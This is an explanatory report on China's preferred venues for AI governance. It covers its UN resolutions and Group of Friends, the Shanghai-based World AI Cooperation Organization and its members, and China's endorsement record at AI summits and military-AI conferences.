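# Where China wants AI to be governed: the United Nations, Chinese-hosted bodies and third-country forums

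## China's stated position and its work at the United Nations

Governments discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in several kinds of venue. The broadest is the United Nations (UN), whose General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote and passes non-binding resolutions. UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union also run AI programmes. Individual governments convene summits and decide whom to invite, as France did in February 2025. Groups of allies, such as the G7 group of rich democracies, agree on positions among themselves before they approach other countries. Two governments can also talk directly, which in AI mostly means China and the United States.

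Since October 2023 the Chinese government has favoured the UN as the place to govern AI. It has argued for this in speeches, in a resolution and through a coalition it leads with Zambia. Since 2025 it has also promoted its own organisation in Shanghai.

Outside states can help with talks as hosts, convenors or third-party brokers, and these roles are easily confused. A host provides the venue and takes no part in the content. A convenor invites the participants and sets the agenda, and may also mediate. A third-party broker is a state or body outside a dispute that carries proposals between the two sides and helps shape an agreement. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, Switzerland was the host, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as co-chairs, acted as convenors under a General Assembly mandate. Neither Switzerland nor the co-chairs had the job of carrying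 offers between China and the United States. A government may willingly attend a meeting in Geneva without wanting a broker, so China's attendance at a meeting is poor evidence of what it thinks about brokers.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles on governing AI, on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. Five days later China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it. The UN issued it as document A/78/565, dated 30 October, less than two weeks after Xi's announcement. It was circulated under five agenda items, ranging from technology for sustainable development to the ban on biological weapons. Any member can request circulation, and it does not imply that other members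 agree with the document.

Much of the Global AI Governance Initiative concerns matters on which few governments disagree in public, such as privacy, bias and human control. Less of it concerns where AI should be governed. China wrote that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". The mention of social systems counts against any forum that picks its members by their form of government. China also opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls. It wanted more representation and a larger voice for developing countries. In the closing sentence, it supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution" to govern AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed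 that last point among the initiative's core components on the day of the launch, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

The wording leaves China a lot of room. China supported discussions, and any institution that follows could be a new agency, a treaty secretariat or an annual meeting with a small staff. China did not say who should convene the discussions or whether the resulting rules should be binding. It objected to exclusive groups that obstruct others. Read literally, this does not cover a small forum that obstructs nobody, though Chinese diplomats may well intend a broader objection. China said nothing about mediators. In the closest passage, it gave a general welcome to governments, international organisations, companies and research institutes that want to take part, which a state offering to broker could cite in support of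 its offer.

### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). It tabled the draft with 54 other countries, which did not include China. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March 2024 as resolution 78/265. By then China had become a co-sponsor, "at the last minute" according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

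The Assembly adopted China's own text, resolution 78/311, on 1 July, again without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) covers ways to help poorer countries develop, use and regulate AI through training, infrastructure and shared technology. The Assembly encourages states to include AI in their national development plans. It also encourages states, especially rich ones, to share knowledge, train staff, set up joint laboratories and transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that lets the technology's owner refuse. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and asks the Secretary-General for a report on the difficulties developing countries face.

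The resolution gives little space to safety. The preamble expresses the standard wish that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and acknowledges that misuse or missing safeguards could cause harm. But the word "testing" appears only once, in a list of the stages of a system's life, and none of the fifteen operative paragraphs deals with evaluating a model before release or reporting accidents. A clause in the preamble explicitly excludes military AI from the resolution.

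The American resolution from March excludes military uses, as China's does. Both open by resolving to bridge digital divides, and both call for technology transfer and training. The American text also lists seventeen things for governments to promote, including risk testing before deployment, channels for outsiders to report incidents, and watermarks on AI-generated content. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. China co-sponsored the American resolution, but the one it drafted itself focuses on development.

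Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, called the two texts complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role", ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also told reporters that military AI mattered and that China broadly supported the idea of a separate resolution on it. He added that China had wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The Assembly adopted narrower wording, which supports "a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" for the UN but grants it no such role over AI rules.

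Foreign Minister Wang Yi (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, said that China's draft resolution had 143 co-sponsors. The UN General Assembly's catalogue entry lists 142: 28 states that tabled the draft and 114 that joined later, counting Equatorial Guinea and Gabon, which appear twice, only once. The co-sponsors include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. ABC News gives 123 co-sponsors for the American text.

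### The capacity-building plan and the Group of Friends

In his speech at a meeting on AI capacity-building in September 2024, Wang went further than the Initiative. China had supported discussions in 2023, but Wang now said that a governance mechanism "in which all countries participate" should be set up within the UN framework. He also announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, with ten actions covering infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data, and safety. The easiest promise to check was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. China and the UN Secretariat had already run the first workshop together in Shanghai, with participants from nearly 40 countries.

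To advance the plan, Wang proposed a "group of friends", the UN's name for an informal group of states that support a cause but have no decision-making power. China and Zambia launched it in New York on 3 December 2024, with representatives of more than 80 countries present, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. The United States, France and the United Kingdom also sent representatives, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, but their attendance does not prove that they support the group.

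The Group's output so far is modest. In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu Cong (2026) counted four open meetings and three workshops in China by May 2026, with nearly 200 representatives of member states taking part. Another workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was due in Zhejiang province at the end of that month, in partnership with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. His count covers only the Group, so it does not show whether China kept Wang's promise of ten.

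China has used UN premises in Geneva in the same way. In November 2025 its mission there organised an event at the Palais des Nations with the missions of Pakistan and Zambia. Tatiana Valovaya, the head of the UN office, gave the opening speech (*Director-General's remarks at the Opening of the "Geneva Dialogue"*, 2025). In July 2026, 19 countries and organisations signed up to a UN-promoted training network in Geneva. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai was a founding member and had helped to coordinate the preparations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). Convening or co-organising in a UN setting gives China influence over the agenda without the suspicion that a purely Chinese event would attract.

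### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, member states promised to create the UN's two newest AI bodies, neither of which originated with China. The General Assembly created both with resolution 79/325, which Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington dates to 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review existing research and publish a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss policy.

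Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations as co-facilitators. In UN practice, co-facilitators collect positions and draft compromises, which is fairly close to brokering, except that they are themselves members of the body that will decide. China did not publicly complain about them at the launch of the Dialogue, and Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, praised the work of the "Coordinators" and Secretary-General António Guterres. This is some evidence that China accepts third countries as intermediaries when all members have appointed them, but it does not show that China would accept one between itself and the United States.

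The public record shows little of what China asked for in the negotiations, because it spoke largely through a bloc. On the day the resolution passed by consensus, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. According to the UN summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, he said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should take this as a retreat from its priorities of capacity-building and a real role for developing countries in AI processes. He did not say what the group had conceded.

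The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 experts whom Guterres had proposed for the Panel. It called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's account, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee. China voted in favour and urged the experts to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

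The experts went beyond it. Their first report, which they presented to the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, covers seven areas, from the state of AI science to child safety. They found that reliable methods of control lag behind what AI agents can do. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the evidence.

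More than 170 countries attended the AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to the EU's diplomatic service in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (EEAS, 2026). The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on "Bridging AI Divides". According to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he called for the UN to be the "main channel" and for a focus on capacity-building. He defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". This presumably refers to American pressure on buyers of Chinese technology, though the summary names no country. The summary mentions safety only through the adjectives "secure" and "reliable". Jia ended with an invitation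 to Shanghai, where China was about to hold its own conference.

Ma had also used the phrase "main channel" ten months earlier. It leaves room for other channels, and in the same speech Ma presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the body China was proposing to set up in Shanghai, as a partner to the Dialogue. Neither he nor Fu repeated the 2023 call for a UN institution to govern AI. The Dialogue falls short of such an institution. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has so far given it no mandate beyond that session.

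### Whose majority?

A sceptic might say that China favours the UN because it can win votes there. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so a government with ties across Africa, Asia and Latin America has an advantage over one whose closest allies are few and rich. The largest coalition there is called the Group of 77 and China, and in the February 2026 vote only Paraguay sided with the United States. China can also use resolutions in disputes outside the Assembly. On the day the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which the United States had co-sponsored, Fu contrasted its call for an inclusive business environment with a proposed US rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Lingua Sinica, a site that follows Beijing's messaging abroad, adds that "friendship" in Chinese Communist Party diplomacy generally carries political expectations, so a group of friends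 is less neutral than its name suggests.

This is partly right, but the votes are weaker evidence than they look. Three of the four Assembly decisions described above passed without a vote. In the fourth, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China, as WTOP reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), so it was hardly a Chinese majority. Another 72 of the 193 members did not vote. China's stated preference on procedure also fits badly with a plan to win by numbers. In the Initiative, it asked for "consensus-based decision-making", which would let any determined objector, including the United States or China, block a decision.

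Developing countries have their own reasons to want AI governed at the UN. Most have no seat in the G7 and little leverage in bilateral negotiations. By the Panel's figures, the United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other participants put safety first. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, demands financing and measurable progress on promises that UN members have already made. China could meet these demands, but so could anyone else with money and chips.

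In 2024, Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the original sponsors of both the American draft in March and the Chinese draft in June. Zambia went on to lead the Group of Friends with China. These countries seem more like governments taking help from whoever offers it than a bloc directed by China.

The two explanations would predict different responses from China if a UN majority asked for something it did not want to give, such as access for outside evaluators to Chinese models or a share of its computing power. No majority has done so yet. Capacity-building requires China to provide some workshops and training places, and the Assembly's resolutions do not bind developers in China or elsewhere.

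## The Shanghai conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In Shanghai, China has asked other governments to join a treaty organisation, whereas at the UN it has sought little more than their votes and co-sponsorship of a draft. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a trade fair and policy meeting held in Shanghai every year since 2018. He suggested Shanghai as the likely headquarters. More than 1,500 prominent guests from 73 countries and regions attended, including the UN under-secretary-general Amandeep Singh Gill, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

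Li spoke before the General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and more than six months before the United States voted against the Panel's experts. Disappointment with those bodies and Washington's attacks on them therefore cannot explain why China turned to Shanghai. China may have preferred a treaty organisation because it needs only governments that are willing to sign, while a new UN institution needs the support of an Assembly in which the United States and its allies negotiate over the wording. This is an inference. Chinese leaders describe WAICO as an answer to demands from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

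### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. Many of its thirteen points concern economic matters such as data supply, computing infrastructure and energy use. The rest show fairly clearly where China wanted AI to be governed.

China named the UN as the main channel for digital governance and backed the Panel and the Dialogue a month before the General Assembly created them. It also encouraged discussions among companies, think tanks and international forums, which could just as easily be held in Shanghai as at the UN in New York.

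For technical standards, China pointed to three existing organisations: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The ITU is a UN agency, while the other two are federations of national standards bodies, in which companies and engineers do much of the drafting.

The point on safety is more detailed than anything in the resolution China had drafted for the Assembly a year earlier. China called for timely risk assessment, management of AI systems according to their level of risk, a testing and evaluation system, sharing of information about threats, and more research on making models interpretable. It did not say who would run the tests or what should happen to a model that failed them.

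All thirteen points of the plan are non-binding. Its capacity-building proposals largely repeat what Chinese diplomats had already offered in New York, including help with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training.

Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the proposed organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

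### Who signed

Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea. On 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres watched, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

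Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors or other diplomats in China, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The regional grouping below comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. SESEC counts Russia as part of Asia.

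| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
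| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the total had reached 38. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun gave that figure without naming the newcomer, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He counted all 38 as founding members, including those that had missed the ceremony.

None of the 37 named countries belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India, South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are also missing, although China had invited Singapore. Thailand is not on the list either, though its prime minister spoke at the opening of WAIC the day after the signing and Chinese state media listed him among the guests who expressed confidence in WAICO.

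SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, their share of the world's people is nearer 40 percent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. China's 2024 UN resolution had 142 co-sponsors, about four times as many governments as have signed up to the organisation. Co-sponsoring a resolution requires almost nothing of a government, while joining a treaty organisation normally requires domestic approval and may require money.

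Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are on the list but also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD-linked body that SESEC treats as WAICO's closest counterpart. WAICO is an additional membership for them, so the list should not be read as an anti-Western bloc. Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an interest in playing down the older body. Its *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organisation of its kind. That is true only if one counts organisations with their own founding treaty and not looser partnerships between governments.

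### What the founding agreement sets up

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, one that belongs to its member states and is not part of any larger body. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and, in SESEC's summary, to respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". Any state may join.

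The World AI Cooperation Organization's two main organs are the Council, which takes decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council may also create working groups and subsidiary bodies, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Observer status would let the UN, or a cautious government such as Singapore's, follow the work without joining.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems from different suppliers work together and supporting open-source software, according to the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, six of which were among the first signatories.

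Three days after the ceremony, the Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) set out three priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The third is supporting the UN and helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact. The guidelines that Ma had named as the first task a year earlier are not among the priorities, although harmonising standards remains one of the organisation's functions.

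Xinhua also said that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its own AI development. Both assurances seem aimed at governments that also buy American technology or want American investment.

Xinhua reported that the agreement covers decision-making procedures and membership, but neither Xinhua nor SESEC explains how the Council votes, how members share the costs or how many ratifications bring the treaty into force. China's control depends more on these details than on the list of purposes. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade earlier, votes depend largely on capital, and China's share of about 26 percent lets it block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. One vote per member would give China much less formal power in WAICO. A consensus rule would let any member,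 including China, block proposals. China's economy is larger than those of all the other known members combined, so any funding formula based on national income would make it the largest contributor.

### Progress since July

WAICO so far exists mainly as an agreement. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified it on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily (北京日报) printed as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Guo said that China was the first member to ratify, so no member had done so in the first three and a half months. He described making the organisation operational as work still to be done, and in Yicai's account he announced no secretary-general, budget or date for a first Council meeting.

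The best-known promise made at WAICO's launch came from China rather than from the organization itself. In his speech on 17 July, Xi pledged 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminars over the next five years, as reported by 李 (2026) in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*. That is about 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each country if China spread them evenly across the more than 130 members of the Group of 77. That many places could help a small ministry's AI office but would hardly affect a national workforce. Only a few months have passed, so it is too early to judge whether China is keeping to the schedule.

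Xi also said China would set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings. China could deliver both without WAICO, through its embassies and existing aid programmes.

Other members have begun to consider what they might gain. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, and Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to a machine-generated summary by Caixin Global. Meeting Hun Manet's request would cost much more than providing training places, and nothing Xi announced commits China to sharing its scarce advanced chips.

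### Complement or rival to the UN

In 2023 China wanted a new AI institution to come out of discussions at the UN, but WAICO is outside the UN system. Chinese officials argue that this does not contradict China's earlier position.

A commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Economic Daily argues that institutions lag behind the technology, and that governance is fragmented and badly under-represents developing countries (经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026)). The complaint about representation is hard to dispute. The UN gives poorer countries votes, but its new AI bodies do not have laboratories or large training budgets. On this view, WAICO would do practical work that the UN leaves undone, in support of goals that UN members have already agreed on.

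Guterres lent the argument some support by coming to Shanghai in person, where the UN had sent an under-secretary-general the year before, and by calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The remark concerns the idea's origin and gives WAICO no standing in the UN. In the same speech, Guterres said that a handful of countries cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". This could be praise for an organisation open to all states, or a reminder that most states are not in it. Caixin Global reported that he also promoted the UN's own capacity-building network and a planned UN fund for AI development. Both would do work close to WAICO's first priority.

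The references to the UN Charter are weak evidence of a link to the UN, because founding treaties commonly invoke it. The preamble of the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, reaffirms the Charter's purposes and principles, yet NATO is not part of the UN. A formal agreement between WAICO and the UN would be real evidence. UN specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union also have their own members and budgets, but each has a treaty relationship with the UN that provides for coordination and reporting. WAICO had no such agreement when it was founded, and Xinhua said only that the members would explore cooperation with the UN. WAICO could still sign one later. The International Organization for Migration worked outside the UN system for 65 years before it joined as a related organisation in 2016.

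Critics suspect that China wants an institution it can steer. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese efforts to build an alternative to existing rules, and compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending abroad. It worries that because most members have limited technical capacity, even an open organisation could lead them all to adopt Chinese standards without being forced to. A small ministry has little reason to write its own specification if Chinese engineers draft a common one, Chinese instructors teach it and Chinese firms sell products that already meet it.

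Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees this as part of a wider race between the United States and China for dominance in AI, which he likens to the Cold War rivalry between Washington and Moscow. Having dozens of countries use its standards would give either side a considerable advantage in that race.

Much of the circumstantial evidence favours the critics. China proposed WAICO, hosts it, and is the only member with companies that build models near the frontier. But Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are used to defending their own interests in international bodies, and the promise that members may work with anyone else leaves them alternatives. WAICO has hardly begun to work, so neither side can cite anything it has done. The choice of the first secretary-general and the origin of the staff will be better evidence of how much control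 China has than any speech so far.

The two readings are also less opposed than they sound. WAICO could train officials in Africa, report its results to the UN and spread Chinese standards through the same programme. A conflict would become visible if members settled a matter in Shanghai that was already before the UN, then brought a fixed position to New York or Geneva. Standards offer an earlier test. In the 2025 Action Plan, China backed the existing international standards organisations. Other countries will be able to amend WAICO's drafts if it submits them to those organisations, but if WAICO publishes its own standards, other countries will only be able to adopt or decline them.

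### Frontier models

WAICO looks reasonably well equipped for training and for sharing technology. Chinese universities can take students, and Chinese companies release models that anyone may download. WAICO could also do useful work on standards, for example by helping members write purchasing rules for AI in hospitals and schools.

WAICO has far fewer means of addressing the risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. SESEC lists mitigating risks and promoting safe AI among WAICO's aims, but the official accounts of WAICO's mandate mention no laboratory for testing models, no duty to report accidents and no right to inspect a developer. The three priorities also omit the testing system and the sharing of threat information that China proposed in the 2025 Action Plan. The promise to avoid unnecessary constraints on members would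 make such duties harder to add.

China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a more ambitious description of WAICO by a Chinese research body, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute. The institute says WAICO's functions include coordinating rules on how to classify the risks of large models, running a dedicated fund for training and computing, and organising joint responses to AI-enabled attacks. These functions are better treated as hopes, because the Foreign Ministry and Xinhua mention none of them. Even the institute lists models that could help to make biological weapons among the subjects for cooperation between the Chinese and American camps, rather than assigning them to WAICO.

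The Council could still set up a working group on frontier safety under its general power to create subsidiary bodies. The group could write common testing methods or give smaller countries a way to learn about dangerous flaws in models they use. In Shanghai, Guterres asked for mutually recognised rules on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, and WAICO could take up that request. However, it could only reach developers in its member countries, and the United States, whose companies build many of the most capable models, has not joined. Other members could examine a Chinese developer only if Beijing agreed, and Xi's offers in July did not include that.

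## Forums convened by third countries, and what Chinese scholars say

The United States has not joined WAICO, so Chinese and American officials cannot meet there as fellow members. They have met at conferences convened by other governments, most of which belong to two series. The first series, the AI summits, began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 with a focus on the safety of the most capable models. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The second series, the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), is an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea and also began in 2023. Each of the seven meetings in the two series ended with a non-binding document for governments to endorse. China took part in all seven and endorsed four of the documents.

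| Meeting | Who China sent | China endorsed? | US endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | Yes |
| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | Government representative at the ministers' session | No | Yes |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice-premier and Xi's special representative | Yes | No |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Yes | Yes |
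| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Government delegation | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Ma Shengkun, deputy director-general for arms control at the Foreign Ministry | No | Yes |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Government delegation | No | No |

### When China signs

China's decisions on whether to sign do not follow America's. The two countries signed together three times, each signed without the other at least once, and neither signed in A Coruña. China has signed at forums hosted by America's NATO allies Britain, France and the Netherlands. It also signed in India, although TIME calls China India's "strategic adversary".

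The content of the documents explains somewhat more. The New Delhi declaration was signed by 86 countries and two international organisations but contains no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). DW (2025) reported that dozens of countries in Paris called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". This wording is close to China's own. The United States and Britain declined to sign. China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought the American absence made Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant.

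Seoul is the exception among the AI summits because China did not adopt its ministerial statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as main participants in the ministers' sessions, and the other 18 all adopted the statement. The hosts had invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A government left out of other sessions has less reason to endorse the result, but CSIS adds that the invitation list was the same as at Bletchley, where China did sign.

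China has also been willing to discuss frontier safety. At Bletchley, Wu called for collaboration to reduce unintended harms from frontier models. He also attended closed-door meetings of government leaders on the second day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). Seoul was China's only refusal in four summits, so any explanation of it is partly a guess.

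The pattern at the military conferences is clearer. China endorsed the first REAIM document in 2023 but neither of the next two, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). In Seoul in 2024, Ma Shengkun urged the major powers to be prudent with military AI and avoid an arms race. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed upholding multilateralism among China's principles. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused foreign media of hyping the matter, but in its account neither Ma nor Mao explained why China had withheld its endorsement.

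China does not seem to be holding out for the UN as an alternative to REAIM. The two are hardly rivals, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the resolutions on military AI that the General Assembly has passed since 2024. In 2025 the Assembly also passed resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained. China is evidently cautious at the UN as well when its own arsenal is at stake.

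Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that only about a third of the countries present in A Coruña agreed to the declaration at first, and that several attendees blamed tensions between the United States and Europe for the hesitation. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown to 45 countries. They include Singapore and Switzerland, as well as Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, which later signed the WAICO agreement. Some of China's partners in WAICO are therefore willing to differ from it on military AI.

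China also uses other countries' summits to promote its position at the UN. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation at Bletchley asked for more representation of developing countries. In New Delhi, Chen presented Xi's initiative and promoted the UN resolution on capacity-building that China had drafted.

TIME described China as "all but absent" from New Delhi, and the Chinese delegation was less senior than the one in Paris. But I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that its vice dean, Liang Zheng, served as the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups. He joined several rounds of preparatory consultations and made recommendations on the summit's final documents. China therefore had some influence on the text before the conference opened.

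China has thus repeatedly accepted other countries as convenors, though none of them was acting as a broker between Beijing and Washington.

### Singapore as convenor

Singapore is a useful case because it has convened Chinese participants both as scientists and as government representatives. In 2025 it held the Singapore Conference on AI, which produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. Officials of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority explain it in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The Consensus is a shared research agenda from more than 100 experts in 11 countries, and it divides technical safety research into three areas:

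- Risk assessment means measuring the harm that current and future systems could do, making those measurements precise and repeatable, and enabling outsiders to audit the results.
- Development means specifying how a system should behave, designing it to meet that specification, and verifying that it does.
- Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when necessary. It also includes monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and research on how society can adapt.

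This kind of research suits rivals fairly well, because developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco can both benefit from a more reliable test without handing over their models.

The Chinese participants included academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They took part as experts, so their support does not commit the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Some policymakers also contributed, but the Consensus is a scientific agenda that governments did not sign. It does not require anyone to fund the research or share the results.

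Singapore has also organised a regional challenge in which experts tested advanced models for safety problems in local languages and cultures. China took part, along with India, Japan, South Korea and several Southeast Asian states.

Singapore had a different experience with the Chinese government on military AI. It co-hosted the 2024 REAIM conference in Seoul, where 61 countries endorsed the blueprint and about 30, including China, did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. Singapore's good relations with Beijing helped little when China had to decide whether to accept a political commitment on weapons.

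### Pax Silica and the invitation to WAICO

Since then, both powers have tried to recruit Singapore to groups of their own. The United States launched its coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025. CNA's *Questions emerge over how Pax Silica initiative can benefit the Philippines* (2026) describes it as a non-binding pact to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals, and also to counter China's dominance. Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains, whereas WAICO's stated purpose is cooperation on AI and its governance.

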